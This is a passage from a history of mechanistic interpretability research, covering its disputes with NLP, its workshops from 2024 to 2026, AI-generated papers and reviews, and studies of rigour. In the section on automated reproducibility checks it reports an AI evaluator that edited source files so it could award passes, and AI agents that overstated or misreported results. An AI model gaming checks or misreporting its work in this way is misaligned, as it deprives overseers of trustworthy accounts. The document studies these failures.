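vector("tie") ≈ α₁ × (clothing) + α₂ × (drawn match) + …

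They called this superposition, four years before Olah's group used the word for neurons. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors easier to interpret. A word's vector is the same wherever the word appears, but activations inside a language model depend on the whole text so far. Anthropic's team and Cunningham and colleagues applied the same basic idea to the much harder problem of extracting features from these changing activations, and could then alter a feature and see how the model's output changed.

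The complaint fits the logit lens much less well. Saphra and Wiegreffe group it with probes that imitate the model's own processing, but their example from NLP dates from 2022, two years after nostalgebraist's forum post. At EMNLP in 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues published a related analysis of how feed-forward layers promote particular words. The lens also needs no training, so it can't learn the answer itself as an ordinary probe can.

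### Who the researchers were

The first main-track papers varied in how much they involved NLP researchers. ROME was partly the work of NLP researchers, including Belinkov. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had co-written a study of BERT's internal geometry in 2019. But Jacob Steinhardt was the senior author of both the grokking paper and Redwood's paper, which Saphra and Wiegreffe count as the MI community's own. Those two papers used methods with a history in NLP, but they did not need a well-known NLP interpretability researcher to get into ICLR.

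Language researchers were more prominent in the next stage, the first ICML workshop. Its seven organisers included Geva and Geiger, who had both published interpretability research at NLP venues, as well as Nanda, Lawrence Chan and the physicist Max Tegmark. Geiger and Saphra were two of the four panellists. The three invited speakers were Olah, David Bau, who worked on ROME, and Asma Ghandeharioun. In their call, the organisers admitted that industry and academia worked fairly separately and used slightly different notation and terminology, and said they wanted to bring the two together.

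By January 2025 some of these people were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) included Geva, Geiger, Bau and Casper as authors, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. The author list shows that critics and specialists from outside the original community were willing to put their names to a shared agenda, though not how much each person contributed.

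### Who reviewed the papers

ICLR publishes referees' reports anonymously, so outsiders can't tell whether the referee who criticized Redwood's paper worked in NLP. The objections could have come from an NLP researcher or from any careful experimenter.

BlackboxNLP publishes its reviewers' names, but not which papers each of them reviewed. Its 2023 committee had 72 members, including Ravfogel, Saphra, Wiegreffe and John Hewitt, who had developed control tasks for probes. The workshop accepted the Othello paper and gave it one of its few talks. One paper is weak evidence, but it suggests that NLP reviewers would accept MI research even while some of them were complaining about the field.

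An NLP reviewer would have understood a patching experiment without a long introduction, but would also have been more likely to recognise it from earlier work. ACL told authors to cite all the relevant refereed work and warned that omissions could affect reviewers' judgement of a paper. But it told reviewers not to penalise authors for missing a recent or little-known preprint. An MI researcher who hadn't read the probing literature therefore took a bigger risk at ACL than an NLP researcher who had never read LessWrong.

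Referees at general machine learning conferences such as ICLR were probably less likely than those at ACL to know the older papers, so some MI work may have looked more original to them. There is no direct evidence that this changed any decision.

### Why MI authors went elsewhere

ACL's rules on preprints gave MI authors another reason to stay away. Authors could not post or update a version of their paper under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. ACL defined a preprint as any unrefereed paper posted online, so a detailed forum post might have counted. Authors could post before that period began, but ACL asked them not to publicise the work further while it was under review. This was inconvenient for people who were used to sharing results immediately and revising them in public.

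Language researchers also disliked the anonymity period. In 2023, Michael Saxon complained that many people studying language models ignored the ACL literature. He partly blamed policies that made it harder for junior researchers to publicise their work than for their rivals at ICLR and NeurIPS. ACL dropped the anonymity period starting with its 15 February 2024 deadline, although submissions still had to be anonymous.

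The anonymity period may not have been worth keeping. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) surveyed 75 NLP researchers, interviewed 14 people and analysed about 1,900 reviews. They found that the period had been largely ineffective, but also that reviewers who knew the authors' identities gave higher scores to papers from elite institutions.

The rule can't have been the whole explanation. In November 2024, nine months after the change, Saphra and Wiegreffe said in a talk about their paper that MI researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". Nine months is a short time for habits to change, but MI researchers also seem to have preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops. While preparing the grokking paper for submission, Nanda said he hoped it would interest more academics in MI, and general conferences drew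 a wider range of them.

Mechanistic interpretability depended least on NLP for its entry to ICLR and NeurIPS, because its researchers did not need ACL's approval before submitting there. Still, language researchers had published patching studies at NeurIPS first, one by Vig in 2020 and another by Geiger and colleagues in 2021.

### What did not come from NLP

MI began as an answer to a problem in computer vision. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe stress how much MI's work on language continued existing research, but they agree that its approach was new and important in computer vision.

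The choice of problems also helped. A paper on modular addition was less likely than one on verb agreement to look like a contribution to linguistics. Language researchers had also studied how models change during training, as Saphra and Adam Lopez did for language models in a 2019 paper. But MI researchers made training dynamics and circuits central to their field, and findings about those subjects were easier to present as discoveries about neural networks in general.

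MI researchers' replies to the charge of reinvention varied in strength. In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste, which doesn't answer a complaint about missing citations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a better reply, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The explanation of induction heads supports this reply because it went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads. With hindsight, one can find a precedent for almost any paper, but earlier work that used a similar method did not necessarily discover the same result.

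Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also think the clash led to a productive exchange between the communities. They are outsiders to the dispute, but they take much of its history from Saphra and Wiegreffe, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They say both communities were pursuing AI safety. This overstates how much the two had in common, since NLP researchers had mostly come to interpretability for other reasons.

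### Why NLP researchers took up the name

Some NLP researchers started to call their own work mechanistic even while they were complaining. Wiegreffe (2023) contrasted prompting a model with "mechanistic interpretability" in *Two Views of LM Interpretability*, a talk at an ACL workshop in July, five months before the panel in Singapore.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the change partly to student interest and funding. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, had asked incoming doctoral students which subject excited them most, and they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability (MI). Supervisors who wanted to recruit them therefore had a reason to use the term. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members fund much of AI safety, had also given millions of dollars for MI research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that student societies at many elite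 universities discussed MI and existential risk over free pizza.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The grants show that money was available, but they don't show that anyone changed a paper's title to get it, and Rush's question was informal. A more innocent explanation is also available: once people used "mechanistic" for any study of a model's internals, the word accurately described what many language researchers had been doing for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that some used it to show that they were taking part in the MI discussion. Nanda welcomed this in 2024, saying he was happy to see the field grow beyond effective altruism.

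Both authors come from the NLP side. They reviewed for BlackboxNLP in 2023 and published their paper there in 2024, where the audience was likely to sympathise. They quote the complaints at greater length than the replies. But they also discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and they credit MI with making interpretability popular. They warn that the whole field could lose resources if people in AI safety lose faith in MI, as some had begun to.

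Their claim that "we are all mechanistic now" applies mainly to people who study language models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who looked more widely at research on explaining AI, say that academics have not broadly adopted the term. Searching Web of Science for 2024 publications, they found 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" and 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They acknowledge that such searches miss blog posts and relevant papers that don't use the phrase. Both accounts can be right if the name spread quickly among language researchers but slowly in medicine and other fields that use machine learning.

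### What a count would add

Counting how often MI papers in the main tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cite earlier NLP research would test the complaints better than collecting tweets. But a low count could mean either that MI owed little to NLP or that it owed a great deal and failed to say so, as the critics alleged. To tell which, the person counting would also have to read the papers and check whether their methods had precedents in NLP.

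Comparing first preprints with published versions would help show what peer review changed. If references to older NLP papers appear only in the published versions, probably either referees asked for them or the authors heard the complaints before publication.

Conference organizers could learn more from their own records, which identify each paper's reviewers and those reviewers' other publications. They could compare the scores that NLP specialists and other reviewers gave to the same MI papers. Lower scores from the specialists, with comments about uncited earlier work, would suggest that MI benefited from being submitted to conferences where fewer reviewers knew that work. Higher scores from the specialists would suggest that NLP researchers, as reviewers, had helped MI papers get into the main track.

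## Workshops at ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 to 2026

Between July 2024 and July 2026, the mechanistic interpretability community held two workshops at ICML and one at NeurIPS. Submissions grew from 143 at the first workshop to 320 at the second and 801 at the third. This was very fast growth even for machine learning, although by 2026 AI tools had made it much easier to produce a plausible-looking paper.

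### Vienna, July 2024

Neel Nanda, one of the organisers, announced the ICML 2024 event as the first academic workshop on MI and called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The dates support his view that the field had won some respect before the workshop, since ICLR and NeurIPS had been publishing papers from his community for more than a year. ICML's workshop criteria support it too. In 2026, at least, ICML judged proposals partly by how their theme connected to papers and earlier workshops at the conference, which is hard to show for a subject that has had neither.

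An earlier proposal for a mechanistic interpretability workshop may have been rejected. ICML and NeurIPS publish only the workshops they accept, so a rejected proposal leaves no public record unless the people who submitted it mention it. Nanda mentioned none in his announcement. A rejection wouldn't prove hostility to the subject, because both conferences turn away many good proposals.

The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted 93 of the 143 papers, or 65 per cent. Their call for papers invited ordinary research as well as software, datasets, tutorials, negative results and "distillations" of poorly explained concepts. Chris Olah, who gave the last talk of the day by video link, had started Distill because academics gave little credit for such explanations.

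The prizes suggest that the organisers were open to criticism of the field. First prize went to a paper on how language models represent categories and hierarchies of concepts. But third prize went to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which proposed statistical tests for whether a supposed circuit has the properties researchers expect. An honourable mention went to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, on the problems with inferring causes from interventions such as activation patching. Its author, Aaron Mueller, later helped organise BlackboxNLP.

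### San Diego, December 2025

The NeurIPS workshop brought in more people from outside the original community. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, five of whom had helped to run the first workshop. The newcomers included Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on both Othello papers; Julius Adebayo, whose experiments had shown that some saliency maps were misleading; and Sarah Wiegreffe, who, with Naomi Saphra, had criticised the MI community the year before. The workshop's own page, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), doesn't list Wiegreffe, so she may have stepped back. It does list Matthew Wearden, the London director of the MATS training programme, so the workshop still had a link with AI safety.

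Olah spoke again, this time as one of three keynote speakers. The others were Been Kim of Google DeepMind, known for interpretability methods that predate MI, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce.

More than 600 people attended, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next workshop, where a large audience helped their case. The number is still striking because there were many other events that day, including CogInterp, which was also about the internal processes of AI models. CogInterp's organisers, among them the language researcher Ellie Pavlick and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, wanted to study the level between a model's behaviour and its mechanisms. For example, they might ask what kind of reasoning a model uses to solve a problem, without tracing every attention head. They explained their subject by reference to MI, which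 they could do only because NeurIPS researchers already knew roughly what MI was.

### Seoul, July 2026

ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) had a much smaller committee of six, and no single institution led it. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, Andrew Lee at Harvard, Iván Arcuschin at Poseidon Research, and the other three at universities in Boston, London and Oxford. Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger and Wiegreffe, who had all published at NLP venues, were no longer on the committee. They were probably absent because ICML had just limited committees to eight people and recommended five or six, not because the two communities had fallen out again.

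In their proposal, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argued that anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. They gave both safety and scientific understanding as reasons to find out. They also promised a debate between "ambitious" researchers, who want to reverse-engineer networks, and "pragmatic" ones, who want to solve particular safety problems in today's models. Nanda had already described his team's move to the pragmatic approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

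The organisers received 801 submissions, two and a half times as many as seven months earlier. Although they were experts in the subject, they often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed. They rejected 59 papers without review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the references contained serious fabrications.

The workshop's organisers ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text reads as AI-generated. It can't detect whether AI also ran the experiments, and a high score doesn't prove that a paper is bad. Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text in over 90 per cent of the spotlight papers, which received the workshop's highest honour. Papers that read as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often.

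Single-author papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 (13 papers) to 24 per cent in 2026 (about 190), and they tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. They account for roughly a quarter of the total growth in submissions. Papers with more than one author still grew more than fourfold, from about 130 to about 610. AI-written solo papers therefore can't explain most of the growth, though AI may also have helped groups to write more.

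The reviews are a bigger problem for anyone who treats acceptance as a sign of quality. Pangram classified 17 per cent of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated, and almost all the 2024 reviews as human-written. Heavily AI-generated papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human reviews. Only 24 of these papers had both kinds of review, but on those the AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. A weak paper could therefore do better because some of its reviews were AI-generated.

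### Was the workshop harder to enter than ICML?

In June 2026, when decisions were due, someone claimed that the workshop had been harder to get into than ICML itself. Stella Biderman of the open-source group EleutherAI, who had been on the 2024 panel, gave a corrected acceptance rate of about 24 per cent for papers presented in person, compared with about 26 per cent for ICML. Saphra recalled a figure of 44 per cent from the email that told authors the results.

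These figures are compatible because the workshop had two kinds of acceptance. ICML had given it space for roughly 200 posters, and more papers than that met the organisers' standard. They accepted the rest as virtual posters, which the 2024 and 2025 workshops had not had. The organisers' numbers of submissions and places give rates close to Biderman's:

| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| In-person places, out of all 801 submissions | about 25% |
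| In-person places, out of the 742 papers sent to reviewers | about 27% |
| All acceptances, as Saphra recalled | 44% |
| ICML's main conference, as Biderman reported | about 26% |

Whether the in-person rate was lower than ICML's depends on whether the count includes the 59 papers rejected without review, but the size of the room determined that rate either way. If Saphra remembered correctly and the email counted all submissions, the organisers accepted about 350 papers, including about 150 virtual posters. Her figure better reflects their standard because it includes every paper they thought good enough. It is well below the 65 per cent of 2024, so by that measure the workshop had become more selective.

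Even 44 per cent can't be compared directly with ICML's 26 per cent, because different papers were competing. A workshop attracts early results and short papers that researchers would not yet send to a main track, but it can also attract finished work. In 2024 the organisers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted. In 2026 they welcomed papers already accepted by ICML's main conference, as well as those under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). A student with a first draft could therefore lose an in-person place to a paper that had already passed ICML's full review, even if the workshop's reviewers were no stricter than ICML's.

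### How much a conference's choice of workshop means

For the 2026 conferences, ICML accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals (18 per cent), and NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid ones (22 per cent). Both rates are lower than the usual acceptance rate for papers, but selection depended heavily on space and competition, so acceptance may be less impressive than the rates suggest.

Neu and Paquette, who chose ICML's workshops, thought that all of the roughly 70 proposals on their shortlist would have made great workshops. Each had about a 63 per cent chance of being chosen. The chairs then grouped the proposals by topic and compared similar ones. At least 60 of the original 247 had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs could accept only a handful of these. Proposals on less crowded subjects had a better chance, so MI may have benefited from being popular enough to draw an audience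 but not so popular that it attracted dozens of rival proposals.

NeurIPS involved many more people in selecting workshops. According to NeurIPS (2026), 353 reviewers took part, and at least two assessed each proposal. The organisers also wanted a balance between research areas, so the reviewers' opinions alone did not decide which proposals were accepted. The acceptance rate was 21.5 per cent in Sydney, 23.6 in Atlanta and 25.4 in Paris. NeurIPS attributed the differences to the number of proposals and rooms, so the lower rate in Sydney is not evidence that its workshops were better.

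The best evidence of acceptance from the MI workshop is that two conferences chose it a total of three times. The 2026 choice is particularly useful because ICML said that first or perhaps second editions were more likely to succeed than long-running series. Neu and Paquette sometimes gave the place to a new group proposing the same topic, but they chose the existing MI organisers. However, this was only the workshop's second time at ICML. These choices show that the conferences considered MI worth discussing, which is what they want from workshops.

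### Vision, practical uses and science

In 2025 Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues brought a workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, to the computer vision conference CVPR. In their proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, they cited the ICML 2024 workshop as evidence that such events were popular. They knew of no earlier MI workshop at a vision conference.

This is odd, because Olah's group had started MI with a vision network. Rott Shaham and colleagues thought vision had since fallen behind because language research was more closely tied to safety. A simpler explanation is that language models had become the most widely used AI systems, and researchers followed them, as Olah's team did in 2021. The organisers of CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* workshop (2025) came mostly from vision research, at places such as MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Adobe.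 They presented MI as a way to make vision models safer and less biased, and to reuse what the models had learned for new tasks. The workshop also offered formal publication, which the ICML workshop didn't.

A month later, ICML hosted Actionable Interpretability, a workshop about using interpretability findings in practice. Its organisers wanted researchers to test whether interpretability helps with large models and real products, but they also invited papers arguing that it shouldn't have to be useful in these ways. People from the older and newer communities were by now working together on large projects. ICML lists 23 presenters for one 2025 workshop poster on a benchmark for MI methods. They include Geiger, Wiegreffe and Arcuschin, who helped to organise MI workshops, and Mueller and Dana Arad from BlackboxNLP.

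NeurIPS has two more interpretability workshops in December 2026, neither with "mechanistic" in its title. *Interpretability as a Science* (Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) will be held in Sydney on 11 December, on more rigorous foundations for understanding language models. Yonatan Belinkov is an author on four of the listed papers and Saphra on two. Stefan Heimersheim, who helped to organise the 2025 MI workshop, is also among the authors, as is Jacob Andreas, who had joked about MI researchers reinventing probing.

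The other workshop takes place in Atlanta on 12 December. In *Interpretability for Discovery*, Bai, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models contain knowledge that people don't have yet. If a model predicts something better than scientists can, they might learn what they have missed by studying its internals. This prospect can excite people who aren't worried about dangerous AI.

### BlackboxNLP in 2026

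The older workshop, BlackboxNLP, continued alongside the new ones. It held its ninth edition with EMNLP in Budapest on 29 October 2026 and included MI in its list of topics (BlackboxNLP, 2026). In 2025 it accepted 28 full papers, fewer than a third of the number at the first MI workshop (BlackboxNLP, *Accepted Papers*, 2025).

The gap exaggerates the difference in popularity. Authors can't submit a full BlackboxNLP paper to ICLR or NeurIPS afterwards, so anyone hoping for a main-track paper has a reason to choose the MI workshop. The figure of 28 also leaves out BlackboxNLP's short abstracts.

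In 2026 BlackboxNLP added a special track for papers that repeat well-known interpretability studies. The organisers were worried because recent studies had found that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Language researchers had found this problem with probes in 2018, at the first BlackboxNLP, and Adebayo and colleagues had found it with saliency maps the same year. Some published findings about BERT and GPT-2 also seemed to hold only for particular models or datasets.

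If a paper reports that a feature in GPT-2 detects sarcasm, an author in the special track might look for an equally convincing feature in an untrained copy of GPT-2, then repeat the study on other texts and a newer model. The organisers asked for controls of this kind and for effect sizes, which show how large a difference is. BlackboxNLP (2026) acknowledged that papers that check earlier results are usually hard to publish. The first MI workshop had also welcomed negative results, but a separate track gives people a better reason to spend months checking someone else's work.

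### A separate conference?

Belinkov and Saphra have both called for a separate conference, and the size of the MI workshop makes this a practical question. Its organisers calculated that two more doublings would bring submissions to about 3,200, roughly as many as ICLR received in 2022. No workshop could handle that many papers in one day and one room.

With a separate conference, organizers could set their own dates, accept as many papers as they had space for, and publish them formally. They would not have to apply to ICML or NeurIPS each time, which may get harder as the workshop series gets longer. They could also choose reviewers who know both the MI and NLP literature, so fewer papers would present old methods as new.

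People in the field also organise events independently of the large conferences. The third New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, NEMI (2026), took place at Boston University in August. Four organisers from universities are planning a seminar, *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*, for October 2027 at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Its subjects include information retrieval, the study of search.

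The main argument against a new conference is that MI researchers would have less contact with other machine learning researchers. At ICML, sceptics can easily drop in on the workshop, and main-track referees from other areas can ask why a result matters. Reviewers who all work on interpretability may be better at spotting a missing citation, but they are more likely to share a paper's assumptions. Students would have a more immediate worry, since a paper at a new conference would probably count for less than one at ICML when they applied for jobs.

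## Growth in the main track and doubts about rigour, 2024 to 2026

MI remained a very small part of the main conference programmes, although the workshops made it look like one of the busiest subjects in machine learning. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 main-track papers from ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It found 100 on MI in 2025, about 0.5 per cent of the 19,800 papers the five conferences accepted that year. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks things up before answering, had 97 papers, and reinforcement learning had about 595.

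MI was growing quickly, though. Khanbayov and Kurban count 13 MI papers in 2023 and 27 in 2024, and report 3.7-fold growth from 2024 to 2025. Some of that growth came from the conferences accepting 38 per cent more papers in 2025, but MI's share of accepted papers still rose 2.7-fold.

### Why the counts differ

These figures depend heavily on how researchers sort papers by topic. Khanbayov and Kurban used a program that picked out the most representative phrases from each paper's title and keywords, then merged different spellings of the same topic. A paper about induction heads that never used the term "mechanistic interpretability" could easily have ended up under another label.

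Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) arrived at a much higher number for 2023 and 2024 in *Position*, an ICML paper. They searched the abstracts of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers for words such as "interpretability", then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one and classed 19 per cent, or about 117, as MI.

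| Count | How it finds MI papers | MI papers, 2023 and 2024 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Labels from titles and keywords, five conferences | 40 | 0.15% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | An AI model's reading, three conferences | about 117 | 0.75% |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | The phrase itself, in the database Web of Science | 32 | not known |

The second count is nearly three times the first, although it covers fewer conferences. It is probably more accurate, because the model could recognise MI under another name. But Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand, and agreed with 22. This is weak evidence of how well the model recognised MI in particular.

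Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, but the search missed relevant work. In PubMed, a medical database, the same phrase mostly returned work on the mechanisms of disease, including a study of brain tumours.

Counting by submission area wouldn't settle the matter either, because authors choose from the conference's list, and the areas on it rarely match a single field. Nanda's grokking paper was listed under social aspects of machine learning, for example, while another MI paper might be listed under language models.

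Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base their forecasts partly on warning signs such as rapid growth at several conferences at once. When they applied these signs to data up to 2022, they flagged 71 topics, of which only 19 tripled by 2025. That is twice the success rate of picking topics at random, but still a weak basis for predicting the growth of any single topic.

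### Prizes and referees' scores

A few major prizes went to work that drew on MI. In 2025 ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to AlphaEdit, which refines the kind of fact editing that ROME introduced so that changing one fact disturbs others less. At NeurIPS that year, a runner-up for best paper was *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. They wanted to know why language models improve so predictably as they get larger. Using a toy model that Anthropic had published on its own site in 2022, they showed that when a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, and that this interference shrinks as the network gets wider:

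error from interference ∝ 1 / width

Like grokking, this was a puzzle that many people outside MI already cared about.

Referees could disagree about whether an interpretability paper was excellent or poor, and enthusiasm inside the community did not guarantee good scores. Before ICLR 2025, the interpretability researcher Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 submission titles and listed the interesting ones, with the referees' scores out of 10 and a personal rating out of 3. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, from OpenAI, received 3, 8, 8, 10 and 10. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, on what these autoencoders fail to capture, received 3, 3, 3 and 5 from referees but 2.9 from Rigg, who liked the idea and its relevance but found the quantitative results unimpressive. These examples come from one person's list, which can't represent the whole field.

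### The complaint about ad hoc methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers to support their argument that researchers who try to explain AI models keep inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. As a result, they argue, nobody can tell whether a new method is better than the last.

The idea came from a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations. Srinivas (2026), who organised it with several co-authors, recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that they were surprised by how few people submitted examples. His favourite submission improved the manufacture of solar cells. He and his colleagues wondered whether the useful work was happening unseen inside companies, so they also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods.

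Of the 617 conference papers, 77 per cent proposed a new method, while 11 per cent formally defined their goal. Just over half reported testing whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11 per cent included a user study. One of the paper's examples is sparse autoencoders, for which researchers have to choose how many features may be active at once, but nobody has clearly specified what this choice means for the resulting explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simpler methods at steering a model.

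In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. The survey is weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability because 24 respondents had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input mattered.

One objection is that deep learning itself advanced for years without much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could at least see their models improving on agreed tests, whereas people working on explanations have no comparable signal. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that computer vision researchers used to measure progress. Moshkovitz and colleagues' reply is good, but it seems to support better tests more than formal definitions, since ImageNet didn't require anyone to define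 seeing.

The paper makes an exception for research whose main aim is to understand networks scientifically, which seems to cover the study of modular addition. But many MI papers open by promising safer or more trustworthy models, so the exception hardly excuses them from showing that their methods help.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also want referees to treat a clear problem statement or a good evaluation as a contribution. They looked only at accepted papers, so they can't show that referees prefer new methods; authors may submit more of them. ICML accepted their paper, which criticised much of what ICML and competing conferences had been publishing.

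### What happens when someone runs the code

Conference referees mostly judge research by the paper's written account. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) investigated what referees miss this way. They chose mechanistic interpretability because its claims are often easy to test by repeating an intervention.

They built an evaluator from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it 30 research projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, half by replicating known results and half by working on open questions such as which circuit detects sarcasm. People had written the other ten. The evaluator checked whether the conclusions matched the evidence, whether the code ran and gave the reported results, and whether the findings held for other models or data. Three of the authors split the projects and applied the same checklists by hand. They needed 2.2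 hours per project on average, and usually more than three for those written by people.

More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one on consistency. Some of the failures were serious. An AI agent replicating the Mary and John study concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. Among the human projects, a repository on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for probing and for testing resistance to attacks, though the accompanying paper reported those results. A notebook in another repository wouldn't open.

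The 90 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. It includes missing software packages and needlessly repeated code, and two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluator three times and passed a check only if it passed every time. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails a sound piece of work 10 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of a false failure is then

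1 − 0.9³ = 27%

and a project has many checks to get through.

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that the human judges had identified, and 51 that they had missed. The judges weren't conference referees, and most of the projects had never been submitted to a conference, so the 51 problems don't show how much peer review would have missed. The comparison between versions of the evaluator is more informative. When it could run the code, it agreed with the judges more than 80 per cent of the time. When it had only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average. A human referee who reads only the paper has the same information as the report-only version, but may do better with it.

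In early tests of the automated checks, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files so that it could award a pass, and the researchers had to restrict its access. People also found 20 problems it overlooked. In one, an AI agent had presented a result from a single translation task as if it covered all the tasks. Still, a conference could use a similar tool to find missing files and wrong numbers before a referee starts reading.

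### When any algorithm fits any network

A study can pass all of these checks and still use a bad test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, found this problem in causal abstraction, the strict approach to MI that grew out of Atticus Geiger's work.

Researchers who use this approach test a proposed algorithm much as Geiger's group did with negation, by swapping activations between prompts. The information they want to swap may not sit neatly in a few neurons, so they first translate the activations into new coordinates, with a reversible function φ:

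new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(a), with one part taken from φ(b))

Here a is the activation for the current prompt and b is the activation for the other prompt. The score is the percentage of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Most researchers have required φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm fits any network under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs still produce different activations and that the right activation could produce any answer. A sufficiently flexible φ can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the desired answer, so the researcher would credit the network with computation done by φ. Hewitt and Liang had raised much the same concern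 in 2019, when they showed that a large probe could memorise its answers.

In experiments consistent with the proof, Sutter and colleagues reached a perfect score on the Mary and John task with language models whose weights were still random. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. An earlier study had used a different task, about whether pairs of objects match, and found that a network's first layer fitted the algorithm best. This pattern disappeared with more flexible choices of φ, so it may have reflected the choice of φ as much as the network.

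Allowing only linear functions would avoid the problem, because the proof doesn't work for them. But a linear φ could miss some information, since other researchers have found evidence that networks store some of it in nonlinear ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, which is the dilemma in their title.

This is a serious problem for causal abstraction, but less of one for MI as a whole. Redwood's researchers found their 26 heads by patching activations directly, without learning a φ, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The paper also found that simpler functions were enough to get a perfect score as the models trained. This hints at a solution, since researchers could report how simple a function can be and still work for the trained network, and compare that with a random network. BlackboxNLP asked for controls of this kind in 2026.

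Peer review didn't prevent these weaknesses, but conferences gave critics a respectable place to describe them. Another critical paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, it found that many algorithms can fit the same network. Its ICLR referee scores in Rigg's list were 5, 6, 6 and 8, higher than those of many papers proposing new methods.

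### What companies still publish themselves

Some of the most influential MI research still gets no formal review. Anthropic's *Research* page lists 35 interpretability posts, and its interpretability team also publishes short notes on the Transformer Circuits site. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the team asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting and said it would probably never turn some of them into papers.

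A method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows how quickly such work can develop. Anthropic introduced it in a paper on its own site in 2026. Like the logit lens, it shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, tables that record how small changes in a layer's activations would affect what comes later, and averages them over many positions in many texts:

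J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

Some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average. Someone then posted an improvement, the R-lens, on the forum LessWrong. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a further version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and weights the groups differently, which in practice mostly means ignoring the bad ones. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project, and Jack Lindsey released the code and an online demonstration. All of this happened within a year, when a conference paper might have gone through one or two rounds of review.

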